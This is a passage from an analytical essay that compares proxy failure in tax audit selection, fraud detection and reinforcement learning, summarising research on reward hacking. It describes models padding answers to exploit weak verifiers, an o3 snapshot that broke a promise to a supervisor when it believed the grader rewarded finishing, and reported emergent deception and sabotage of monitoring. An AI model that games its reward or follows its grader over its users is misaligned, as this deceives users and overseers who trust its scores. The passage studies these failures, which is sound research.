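Differences in method probably explain much of this gap. Black and colleagues leave out some costs, include some tax that the IRS would never collect, and combine the findings of research audits with the cost of ordinary ones. This combination especially inflates the estimated return on auditing low earners, whose ordinary audits are often just letters. Black and colleagues also simulate choosing new returns to audit, whereas Boning and colleagues studied the results of actual audits, so there may be some very productive low-income audits that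 the IRS has not tried. Boning and colleagues' estimates still seem the better guide to where to spend the next dollar.

Their results are weaker evidence against the argument that broad, light enforcement deters the general public, because tracking people who were audited doesn't reveal whether their neighbors became more honest. A limited budget may also be enough to deter one group but not another. The office from the first section, for example, has 1,000 cases of each type and 1,000 hours. If a person caught cheating had to repay the money plus an equal penalty, someone who cared only about money would cheat whenever the chance of an inspection was below 50%. The office could inspect every type A case, which would stop deliberate cheating there, or about 7% of type B cases, which would stop almost none.

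But light enforcement mainly deters the errors it can detect. A letter asking for proof that a child lives with the claimant gives nobody a reason to report more business income. Elzayn and colleagues cite research suggesting that audits can also dissuade people from claiming benefits for which they qualify. If an eligible parent stops claiming the EITC after an audit, the government saves money in later years, and the saving will count as a success in a study that measures deterrence by revenue.

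### The burden on honest people

If the same office spends its 1,000 hours on type A cases, it finds about $47,000 more than it would on type B, but it inspects 400 people who made no error instead of about 53. If a needless inspection does more than about $135 of harm to each of the 347 extra people, type B is the better choice.

That calculation assumes every inspection is equally unpleasant, but a 15-hour inspection is presumably worse than a one-hour one. If it is more than about 7.5 times as bad, type A is easier on honest people overall. Agencies seldom measure how much worse the longer inspections are.

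An audit that costs the IRS little may still burden the taxpayer. Elzayn and colleagues report that in 2014, 94% of EITC audits took place by mail, and about two-thirds took place before the IRS paid the refund. The average credit was $2,122. A family can wait months for a large part of its refund because of an audit that cost the agency $23. Lower-income households may also struggle to understand the notice, gather documents or find expert help. Black and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure taxpayers' costs and that the cost of an audit to society may be quite different from their estimate.

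### What the defense needs to be true

The defense depends on the findings being correct. It would be weaker if, in the original example, the office later reversed a third of the type A findings, perhaps because it had counted unanswered letters as errors.

| | Type A, as first recorded | Type A, after reversals | Type B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits per 100 inspections | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Money found | $18,000 | $12,000 | $200,000 |
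| Money found per hour | $180 | $120 | about $133 |

Type A falls below type B. This happens once the office reverses findings worth about 26% of type A's money, assuming that all of type B's findings stand. If each of the 20 reversals also takes an hour of staff time, type A's return drops to $100 an hour. Type B might have reversals too, especially if the people involved can afford lawyers, and losing a tenth of its money would lower its return to $120 an hour. An office can't know which type is the better use of its time until it has tracked both to the end of the appeals.

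The argument also requires a budget that the people choosing the cases can't change. A manager usually can't change the number of mail and field examiners. Black and colleagues note that the supply of auditors with a particular skill may matter more than the amount of money, and an examiner trained to check children's documents can't immediately take over a complex business audit. Over a decade, though, staffing is a choice, and a government that cuts the staff who handle difficult cases can't very well cite the shortage as its reason for avoiding them. Between 2010 and 2019, the number of examiners who worked by mail fell by 15%, while the number who worked in person fell by 25% to 40%. The audit rate for people with incomes of $1 million to $5 million fell from about 8% in 2010 to 2.2% in 2016.

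The cost of an audit also depends partly on earlier decisions. Low-income audits are cheap because the IRS decided to conduct them by mail and to treat a failure to reply as noncompliance. If it telephoned everyone who didn't reply, those audits would cost more and probably find less, so they would rank lower.

Finally, people must not be able to escape inspection by making themselves expensive to inspect. Elzayn and colleagues warn that if the IRS avoids the taxpayers most likely to contest an assessment, this may be unfair or create perverse incentives. Suppose the IRS audits every return expected to yield at least $20 per dollar spent on the audit. If a business owner hides $40,000 of tax and the audit would cost $1,000, it would yield $40 per dollar, so the IRS audits the return. If the owner spreads the income across several companies and the cost rises to $3,000, the audit would yield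 only about $13 per dollar, so the IRS leaves the return alone. The $40,000 is still unpaid, and the owner has a good reason to use the same arrangement next year.

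## The view that any strong optimizer finds the cheapest route to its score: reinforcement learning

A business owner who spreads income across several companies to avoid an audit has to search for a gap in the rule that selects whom to audit. In reinforcement learning, the training process does this search, since it reinforces any behavior that scores well, even one that doesn't accomplish the intended task.

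On this view, an imperfect score and a strong enough search are sufficient for a system to settle on easy successes, even without a careless designer, a biased record or a badly chosen bonus. The view requires that imperfect scores nearly always reward some harmful change in behavior, which is a mathematical question. It also requires that training find such changes in practice, which must be shown by experiment.

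Clark and Amodei (2016) described the usual example, an AI system that played a boat-racing video game and drove in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, notes that simple algorithms found such tricks more or less by accident, and that training reinforced them because they scored well. But power-ups are an obviously poor proxy for winning a race, so a supporter of the wrong-target view could blame the designer. A harder question is whether a careful designer could have written a score that was safe to maximize.

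### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a complete rule for behavior, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. Let J_true(π) be the average true reward that policy π earns, and let J_proxy(π) be its average proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

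J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the score but makes the real result worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the score never makes the real result worse, though it may not improve it.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. Each room has a true value to the owner and a proxy reward for the robot.

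| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy reward | Hackable? | Switch that raises the proxy and does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | From bedroom and kitchen to attic alone |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | From kitchen alone to attic and bedroom |

In the last two rows, the proxy counts rooms. This is safe as long as any two rooms together are worth more than any single room, but it fails when the kitchen is worth more than the other two combined. A tax office that counts hits has the same problem, because two $300 errors count for more than one $10,000 error.

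### Why almost every proxy is hackable

In the table, the robot either always cleans a room or never does. If it can also clean a room some of the time, even the proxy in the first row becomes hackable. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. It earns a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 1.5. Another policy cleans only the attic, 60% of the time, and earns 0.6 on both rewards. Switching to the second policy raises the proxy reward by 0.1 and lowers the true reward by 0.9.

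The same thing happens with almost any pair of rewards. Write the true values as a list r, the proxy rewards as a list q and the probabilities of cleaning each room as a list p. The two scores are then the weighted sums r·p and q·p. Now change p by a small step in the direction

w = q/|q| − r/|r|,

where |q| and |r| are the lengths of the two lists when drawn as arrows. If θ is the angle between the arrows, each unit of the step changes the scores by

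proxy: |q|(1 − cos θ)

true: −|r|(1 − cos θ).

The proxy rises and the true reward falls unless the arrows point the same way (θ = 0), which means the two rewards rank every policy identically. The only other exception is a reward that gives every policy the same score.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for any environment with a finite number of situations and actions. They replace the cleaning probabilities with how often a policy is expected to take each action in each situation, giving later actions less weight. If the system can vary its behavior slightly in every direction, the only unhackable proxies are the two exceptions above. This holds even if the system is limited to policies that score close to the best possible on the proxy, or to policies with almost no randomness.

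The theorem doesn't apply if a designer restricts the system to a finite list of policies. In that case there is nearly always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward in some useful way. But the proof constructs that proxy from the true reward, so it offers little help to a designer who can't write the true reward down.

### Imperfect models of the world

Some systems plan with a learned model that predicts what each action will lead to. Such a system can go wrong even if its reward is perfect. For example, a delivery robot whose model underestimates how slippery a floor is may choose a shortcut where it will fall.

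*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the theory to this case. It defines a model as exploitable if the model ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. The earlier proof doesn't carry over, because an error in predicting one step changes the robot's predicted position at the next, and the value of a policy is no longer a simple weighted sum. The new proof uses small changes to a policy instead. If any change improves the predicted result and worsens the real one, the model is exploitable. If no such change exists, either the model and reality rank all policies identically, or all policies have equal value in one of them. The theorem about rewards follows as a special case.

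Restricting the system to a finite list of policies no longer guarantees that a safe, useful model exists. The paper also corrects a small oversight in the guarantee for rewards. That guarantee fails if the policies vary along only one dimension, because a second reward can then only rank them in the same order, in reverse or as equals.

There is some comfort for designers who can tolerate small mistakes. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the model's probabilities for what happens next are off by at most δ. The designer accepts reversals in which either the model or reality sees a difference of no more than ε between the two policies. No larger reversal can occur if the system's planning horizon is at most

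H = ½[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

The horizon here is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which the system discounts each further step. With ε = 1 and an error of 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Cutting the error to 0.01% extends it to 101 steps, so with a model a hundred times more accurate, the system can safely plan only about nine times as far ahead.

These theorems rule out a perfectly safe proxy in most settings, but they don't show that training will do much harm. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy may never be hacked, because their definition counts every reversal, however small or unlikely to be reached in training. They note that a system learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its score would give no credit for it. They also wrote in 2022 that developers who took some care had usually avoided reward hacking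 in practice.

### Training against a rubric

Many questions have no answer that a program can check, so developers write a rubric for each one. A rubric for a medical question might give five points for naming the likely cause and three for explaining when to seek urgent care. An AI verifier decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the share of available points that the answer earns.

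Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts. They used either a weak or a strong verifier. As a held-out check, a panel of three leading AI models from different companies applied the same rubrics but played no part in training. The weak verifier agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong one agreed on 92% of both.

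With the weak verifier, reward rose sharply in both subjects, while the panel's score rose much less and then leveled off. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the verifier had newly credited and calculated what share of them, weighted by points, all three panel members rejected as unmet. That share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science.

Results on HealthBench, an outside medical test, support the panel's verdict. The model trained with the weak verifier scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong verifier kept improving to the end.

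The strong verifier also gave false credit, but the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. This counts against the idea that more training always means more hacking. The optimizer was the same with both verifiers, and the better one kept false credit from dominating.

But the strong verifier did not solve the whole problem. The panel compared medical answers from before and after training with that verifier. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged the answers without them. On seven-point scales, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

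Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the points were for including something, and less than 9% were for getting facts right or leaving things out. The trained models wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, and the researchers ran each setup only once, but it makes sense because people writing a rubric can list the facts an answer should contain much more easily than every way it might mislead.

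A supporter of the wrong-target view could fairly cite this result as evidence, since the rubrics left out part of what makes an answer good. The optimizer view adds a reason to expect trouble even from a reasonable rubric, which is that training can produce answers that exploit whatever the rubric omits. An omission that barely affects the grading of ordinary answers can then matter a great deal.

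### Training when the true reward is known

A panel of AI models can make the same mistakes as the verifier. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task in which a program can calculate the true reward for every answer.

The task is to explain the decisions of an access-control system, which allows or blocks a request by applying fixed rules to ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. A good explanation cites the features that settled the decision and no others. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can find, for each decision, every smallest set of features that settles it.

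The true reward is 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. Precision P is the share of cited features that matter, and recall R is the share of a sufficient set that the explanation cites. If three features matter, an explanation that cites only those three earns 1. One that also cites five irrelevant features has perfect recall but a precision of 3/8, so it earns about 0.55.

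The researchers built seven types of flawed verifier, each with a fault in one stage of the scoring. They trained the same small model against each for 150 steps. The exact verifier also scored every answer but did not influence training. The model started with a true reward of 0.731. The table gives its final true reward on rules it had not seen in training, with two figures where the researchers ran the test twice.

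| Verifier used in training | Final true reward |
|---|---|
| Exact scoring | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only that the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks recall but not precision | 0.692 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.714 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.641 |
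| Uses a set of rules with one missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Confuses similar features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Relies on a language model to read the explanations | 0.865 |

The second and third rows are clear cases of reward hacking. If three features are enough to settle a decision, the same three plus five others are also enough, so a verifier that checks only for sufficiency never penalizes padding. In the two runs with that verifier, the average number of features cited rose from between five and six to 7.5 in one run and 8.6 in the other. On the unseen rules in the first run, the verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667.

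The verifier that checked only the decision failed differently, because almost every attempt stated the right decision and scored 1. In 137 of the 150 steps, subtracting the group's average left zero for every attempt, so the model had nothing to learn from. Random misreading at 30% did about as much harm as the padding, even though the verifier did not overstate the result. A fall in true reward is therefore not enough to show that a model has hacked its score.

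The last three rows fit poorly with the optimizer view. Those verifiers were imperfect, so the theorem of Skalse and colleagues does not guarantee that they were safe, yet training against them did little or no measurable harm. They still ranked most answers in the right order, and this kind of training depends mainly on the ranking within each group of attempts. The result for the language-model verifier surprised the researchers, who had informally expected the model to exploit its generous scores at the start.

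Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that verifiers are dangerous when they overrate a behavior the model can easily reach. Their conclusion is narrower than the claim that any imperfect score will be hacked, and it fits the evidence better. But training a small model for 150 steps is a mild test, and a stronger search might have found faults in the verifiers that looked harmless.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different software and settings, the sufficiency verifier lowered the true reward in all ten runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven. But the loss compared with exact scoring was between 0.02 and 0.10, whereas it averaged 0.22 in the original experiment. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, but none accounted for it.

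### Learning to follow the grader

Padding works only on some verifiers. A more general strategy is to work out what the verifier rewards and do that. This habit is hard to detect, because a model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its users whenever the grader and the users agree.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created disagreements on purpose. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of computer code and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

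gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate of the same style when users prefer it.

If a model used a style 80% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that followed its users' preferences instead would have a negative gap. Comparing two opposite sets of documents matters because a model told only about the grader's taste might reasonably assume that users share it.

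The researchers applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the model favored the grader more strongly as training went on. Its choices between the other authorities changed much less, which suggests that the later snapshots weren't simply better at learning from the documents. The trend toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

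They also tested a choice with higher stakes than coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and it could complete its task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while the other set swapped these two preferences.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
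|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot broke its promise less often than the early one when the documents described the grader as rewarding honesty. Someone who tested only that condition would have concluded that training had made the model more honest.

The experiment covers one training run, and the documents gave the model false beliefs. The snapshots also lacked the safety training that a company would add before release. The result therefore shows what reinforcement learning can do to a model when nothing counteracts it, which may be quite different from how the released o3 behaved.

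Højmark and colleagues found a similar effect in two models that other researchers had deliberately trained to hack rewards. The average gap in favor of the grader's coding style rose from 33 points to 86 in one model and from 2 points to 15 in the other. Neither style was a way of cheating, so the models seem to have learned something broader than particular ways to cheat.

Models may learn worse things than how to write in the style a grader prefers. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, examines how learning to hack changes a model's other behavior. According to Rogero's summary, it drastically increased other unwanted behavior, including deception, disruption of monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behavior from casual conversations but not from more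 complex tasks. If that holds generally, developers can't judge how serious a hack is by looking only at the task where it occurred, because a model that cheats harmlessly on a trivial programming exercise may have become less trustworthy on other tasks.

### The pull toward checkable tasks

Developers can guard against unreliable verifiers by training on tasks that are easy to check, but this creates another streetlight problem. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team, which develops Alibaba's AI models, explains that researchers make automatic checking possible by rewriting tasks to suit the verifier, dropping tasks that are hard to check, or scoring only some aspects of the work. Training then drifts away from the open-ended work that people want done. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, finds that the difficulty of checking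 an agent's work often limits training more than the agent's ability does.

The Qwen team explains the difficulty by listing three requirements for a good verifier: it must be cheap enough to run at scale, reflect what the user wanted, and stay reliable as the model gets better at exploiting it. Software tests are cheap and fairly hard to fool, but cover only a small part of what users want. AI judges can assess more of what users want, but stronger models learn to exploit them. Human experts are good at judging what users want and are hard to fool, but they cost far too much to grade millions of attempts.

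The arithmetic of training adds to the pull. A task on which every attempt earns the same reward teaches the model nothing. If a model makes eight attempts and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of a mixed result is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

This is about 99% for a task the model solves half the time, but only 8% for one it solves 1% of the time. A developer will therefore learn much more per dollar of computing from the first kind of task, just as a tax office may find more money per dollar by sending letters.

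As with tax audits, the easy choice can be the right one. The Qwen team found that the tasks its model never solved were much more likely to have unclear instructions or tests that didn't match the instructions. Dropping the unsolved tasks saves computing time and keeps the model from learning from false signals. But a broken task and a worthwhile task that is very hard both appear in the records as repeated failures, so someone has to examine them to tell which is which.

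Models also hack the reward on tasks whose results can be checked. In one of the Qwen team's programming runs, the share of solutions that passed the tests stayed high, but the share the model reached legitimately fell sharply late in training. When the team trained models to build web pages and had an AI judge grade the code and screenshots, the models learned to write longer and longer code.

Developers have made instruction following checkable by narrowing the task to requirements that a program can verify. For example, a user might ask for an explanation of a scientific idea that contains exactly five numbers. A program can count the numbers but can't tell whether the explanation is any good. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained small models in five configurations, using such a program to supply the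 reward. The average score for meeting the requirements rose from 27.0 to 44.9 out of 100, but the quality of the answers, which an AI judge rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.5 to 3.0.

Models gained points under the rubrics by writing more, but here a model can get full marks by writing almost nothing. Yoon and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large commercial model, a request with the five-number requirement, and it replied with little more than five numbers. The program gave the reply full credit, while a panel of AI judges rated it 2 out of 10. Without the requirement, the model's answer to the same request scored 9.3.

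A developer could easily miss this loss of quality, because published tests often rely on the same checks as training. Yoon and colleagues point out that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures instruction following only by whether answers meet the checkable requirements. A model trained on such a score would rise in the ranking while its answers got worse.

Developers can also learn from the people who use their models. Users know what they wanted, but they seldom say whether they got it. The Qwen team analyzed more than 535,000 exchanges between the company's engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the engineers' replies gave no clear verdict on the assistant's work, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. Training on this feedback improved results on five internal tests, so it is possible to train models on open-ended work. But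 users can complain only about the faults they notice, so they will often not object to a wrong answer that looks right.

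## Whether tax audits, fraud detection and reward exploitation are one failure

If the optimizer view holds everywhere, the other three criticisms are special cases of it. A poorly chosen tax target, a lopsided police record and a reward for finding fraud would all be cases of giving an imperfect score to something that maximizes it, and the same remedies should work on all three. The alternative is that an audit office and a training run resemble each other only in their results.

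In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) make a broad case for a single mechanism, which they call proxy failure. They open with Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid residents for dead rats and later, when the corpses piled up, for the tails alone. Rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, and some residents bred rats for the bounty. John and colleagues argue that two conditions create pressure toward such a result, even if nobody intends it. Somebody or something must reward or select on the basis of the proxy, and there must be ways to raise the proxy that don't serve the goal.

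Both conditions hold in tax audits, fraud detection and reinforcement learning, but they are so general that they would hold almost anywhere. The three cases look less alike when compared directly.

| | Tax audits | Fraud detection | Reward exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what optimizes | The tax agency, through its models and examiners | Managers, staff and the software they buy | The training process |
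| Target | Probability of an error, or dollars of one kind | Frauds flagged, debts raised, money "protected" | The verifier's reward |
| What matters | Unpaid tax, deterrence, the burden on taxpayers | Stopping real fraud without accusing honest people | Work that does what the user wanted |
| What makes a case easy | A cheap letter, or a small but near-certain error | A person who doesn't reply or has lost old records | A behavior that the verifier overrates and the model can easily reach |
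| Who bears the error | Honest people under audit, and the public that loses the tax | People wrongly accused, and victims of missed fraud | Users, and developers who trust the score |
| Can the optimizer alter the measure? | Partly, by counting unanswered letters as hits | Yes, by changing forms, deadlines or the definition of fraud | Only if the model can reach the verifier, but it writes everything the verifier grades |
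| Speed of the loop | Years | Hours to weeks for cards, years for benefits | Every training step |

The rat catchers of Hanoi wanted a high count and training favors whatever scores high, but a taxpayer wants a low audit score. The main tax finding also doesn't depend on anyone changing their behavior in response. Black and colleagues simulated a single round of selection from a fixed set of returns, and the most accurate classifier still missed most of the money.

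The speed of the feedback loop matters because a slow loop gives people time to complain. The IRS has used classification models to help select audits since the 1970s. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) describes a card-fraud classifier that retrains daily. A reinforcement learning run can find and reinforce a shortcut before anyone has read the outputs.

### Four ways a proxy fails

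In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide such failures into four variants, which often occur together:

- Regressional: the highest scores are partly luck, so choosing them selects error along with the goal.
- Extremal: very high scores come from unusual cases, where the old link between score and goal no longer holds.
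- Causal: the person using the measure intervenes in a way that breaks its link to the goal.
- Adversarial: somebody else, with different aims, breaks the link.

Regressional failure is the mildest. Suppose a score equals the goal plus random noise, and the goal and the noise follow bell curves of equal width. A case that scores 10 points above average will then be, on average, 5 points above average on the goal. The score overstates the difference, but higher-scoring cases are still better on average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this pattern can reverse. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, then among the top scores a higher score goes with less of the goal. OSHA's list of workplaces with one bad year of injuries is a regressional case, and averaging over four years reduced the noise.

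The tax classifiers fit the extremal variant better. Across the whole population, the chance of an error seems a reasonable proxy for the money involved, because both the chance and the average amount are high at high incomes. But it was no longer a good proxy among the returns that the more accurate classifiers scored highest. Taxpayers add an adversarial element when they rearrange their affairs to avoid being selected for audit.

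Whether a failure in fraud detection is causal or adversarial depends on who is treated as being in charge. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades. This is a causal failure if the teacher runs the system, but not if someone else uses the grades to judge the teacher. If Michigan's agency is treated as the body in charge, its failure was causal, because it wrote a rule that turned a missing reply into a finding of fraud, which raised the count without changing the amount of fraud. Robodebt is closer to an adversarial failure, because ministers wanted savings and officials supplied debts, much as the worker in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supplies whatever the employer can count. Card thieves who change their methods are adversaries in the ordinary sense.

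In reinforcement learning, padded answers are mainly an extremal failure, because training pushed the answers outside the range where the rubrics worked well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did not expect adversarial failures, because its models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, but it warned that this could change. The late o3 snapshot kept or broke its promise depending on what it believed the grader rewarded, which suggests that this has begun to change.

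These distinctions affect the choice of remedy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional failure as seemingly the easiest to beat, since a statistician can discount high scores for luck. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply outside the familiar range. An adversary can also respond to whatever remedy is chosen.

### Changing the cases instead of predicting them

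Some learners improve their scores by changing the cases they face. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as any change in a system's inputs caused by its own behavior. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score either by predicting better or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict.

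In one of their tests, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers that average zero. It is scored on squared error and is meant to guess zero for both. But guessing above 0.5 for the second number makes the first number exactly zero in the next round, and a learner that exploits this fails the test. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, guessing zero for both gives an average squared error of 2 per round. Always guessing slightly above 0.5 for the second number lowers that to about 1.25, because the error on the second number rises by about 0.25 while the error on the first disappears.

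Ordinary learners, which adjust only to their current error, passed. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The definition of error stayed the same, but with large populations the learners often failed. Copies that happened to guess high had lower errors later, so the training kept them. In a second test, a selfish move gained half a point immediately but lost a full point in the next round. One common method failed this test in three of five experiments, even without population-based training.

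Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Recommendations affected readers by design, so the simulation shows that a training method can strengthen such effects, but it doesn't show how large they are on real sites.

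A fraud office that counts missing replies as hits can do the same thing without a learning algorithm, by sending a more confusing letter. If headquarters tells every office to copy the forms of those with the highest hit rates, it is running a crude version of population-based training, and the most confusing letters will spread even if nobody knows why they produce more hits.

### A rule that looks right on its own data

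An office in this position may see nothing wrong in its records. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied predictions that influence the data by which people later judge them. Let D(θ) be the data that result from using rule θ, and let ℓ(z; θ) be that rule's error on case z. A rule θ* is performatively stable if

θ* minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)] over all θ, with z drawn from D(θ*).

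No other rule would have done better on the data that θ* produced, so retraining gives the same rule back. Here is an invented example:

- Fraud occurs in 10% of type A claims and 30% of type B claims, but an office inspects only type A and records every other claim as clean.
- Its records show 10% fraud in A and none in B, so a retrained model again sends inspectors only to A.

Inspecting only type B would be equally stable and would find three times as much fraud per inspection. Perdomo and colleagues contrast stability with performative optimality, which judges each rule on the data that rule would produce. Using that standard still wouldn't help this office if it measures error by predictive accuracy. The type A rule has the lower error because unrecorded fraud isn't counted as error, and an office that inspected nothing would predict its own records perfectly.

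Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a predictor can match the outcomes it helps to produce, in every group anyone checks, and still explain none of the variation in them. A good score on an agency's own records is therefore weak evidence that its rule is good. The same problem affects the police urn, in which patrols generate the records that direct later patrols, and a language model graded only by its own verifier.

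### Where the cases differ

Unlike a fixed set of software tests, taxpayers adapt to the rule. Suppose a tax office inspects a group whenever its model predicts that more than half will cheat, and everyone in the group complies in years with inspections and cheats in years without them. A model retrained on the previous year's returns will alternate forever between predicting 0% and 100% cheating. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, use an abstract version of this example to show that a stable rule may not exist. They also prove that a learner can reach stability by choosing at random among the models that many common training methods produce along the way. This prevents endless retraining but doesn't guarantee a good result.

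People who adapt to a model can mislead it even when they respond honestly. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) describes applicants who genuinely improve themselves to satisfy the last rule they saw, while the decision-maker retrains mostly on labels from its own model. The acceptance rate rises every round, even though the share of qualified applicants may fall. With one human label for every 20 from the model, the rule tended toward accepting everyone in many of the paper's datasets. The problem is probably worse with tax evaders, who can satisfy a rule dishonestly.

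An audit model also can't rewrite its own records. It ranks returns, and examiners determine the findings. The IRS's random audits kept the model's training data largely independent of its rankings, but this protection has weakened now that AI models choose most of the research sample. A language model has a more direct way to alter its training signal if it can access the verifier. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* distinguishes reward hacking from "wireheading," in which an agent manipulates the reward signal itself.

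Agencies answer to courts and legislatures, and Neth's analysis helps show how much that accountability matters. It starts from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem that if resources are limited and a proxy leaves out some of what matters, maximizing the proxy pushes whatever it leaves out to the lowest possible level. The harm depends on how low that level is. In Neth's example, two goods have a total value of x + y, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Starting from x = 3 and y = 3, maximizing x alone leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, so the total falls from 6 to about 4.25.

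Now suppose x is fraud found, y is care with the evidence, and a court requires y to be at least 2. Maximizing x then gives x = 4 and y = 2, and the total is still 6. The office still maximizes only fraud found, but the legal minimum prevents the loss. Courts can be slow to set such a minimum, as in Australia, or can side with the agency, as they did for years in the Netherlands. A training run has no such limits unless its developers add them.

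### Whether remedies transfer

If the cases share a mechanism, a remedy that works in one should work in another for the same reason. Corrected targets provide some evidence of this. Counting dollars instead of errors improved the audit simulations, and penalizing padding improved the explanations in the access-control experiments. Both changes restored something the target had left out, so the tax classifiers and the padded answers look like one failure, at least when the number of audits is fixed. Robodebt looks like a different failure, because its managers had reasons to keep the old count.

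Secrecy probably transfers less well to model training. A taxpayer who files once a year learns little about the IRS's confidential rules, but a model in training receives a reward for each of thousands of attempts, so it can learn what a hidden verifier rewards without seeing the rules. Hiding a held-out check is more promising because it gives the model no reward to learn from.

Krueger and colleagues found that a remedy can work on one problem and not on another, even when they designed both to show the same fault. They rotated learners among copies of the environment, so that if a learner manipulated one copy, the next learner there would get the benefit. This brought failures in the simple tests down to nearly normal levels but did not work well in the news simulation. A benefits department could try the same thing by moving managers between offices every few months, so that whoever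 sends out a confusing letter doesn't get credit for the missing replies. If false findings fell in those offices but not in a comparison group, that would be better evidence of a shared mechanism than any resemblance in the table.

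## How much goes unfound, and how anyone can tell

Critics who argue that a selection rule leaves a larger problem untouched need an estimate of what the rule missed. An office's records can't provide one, because they contain only what inspectors found. The IRS uses random audits to estimate how much unpaid tax it misses, and GAO has used simulations to estimate the cost of undetected fraud. Researchers who test AI agents, models that carry out tasks through a series of actions, plant opportunities to cheat and count how often the agents take them.

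### The tax gap

The tax gap is the difference between the tax people and companies owe and the tax they pay voluntarily and on time. The IRS estimated it at $496 billion a year for 2014 to 2016, about 15% of the tax owed. The largest part, $278 billion, was income tax that individuals understated on returns they filed on time.

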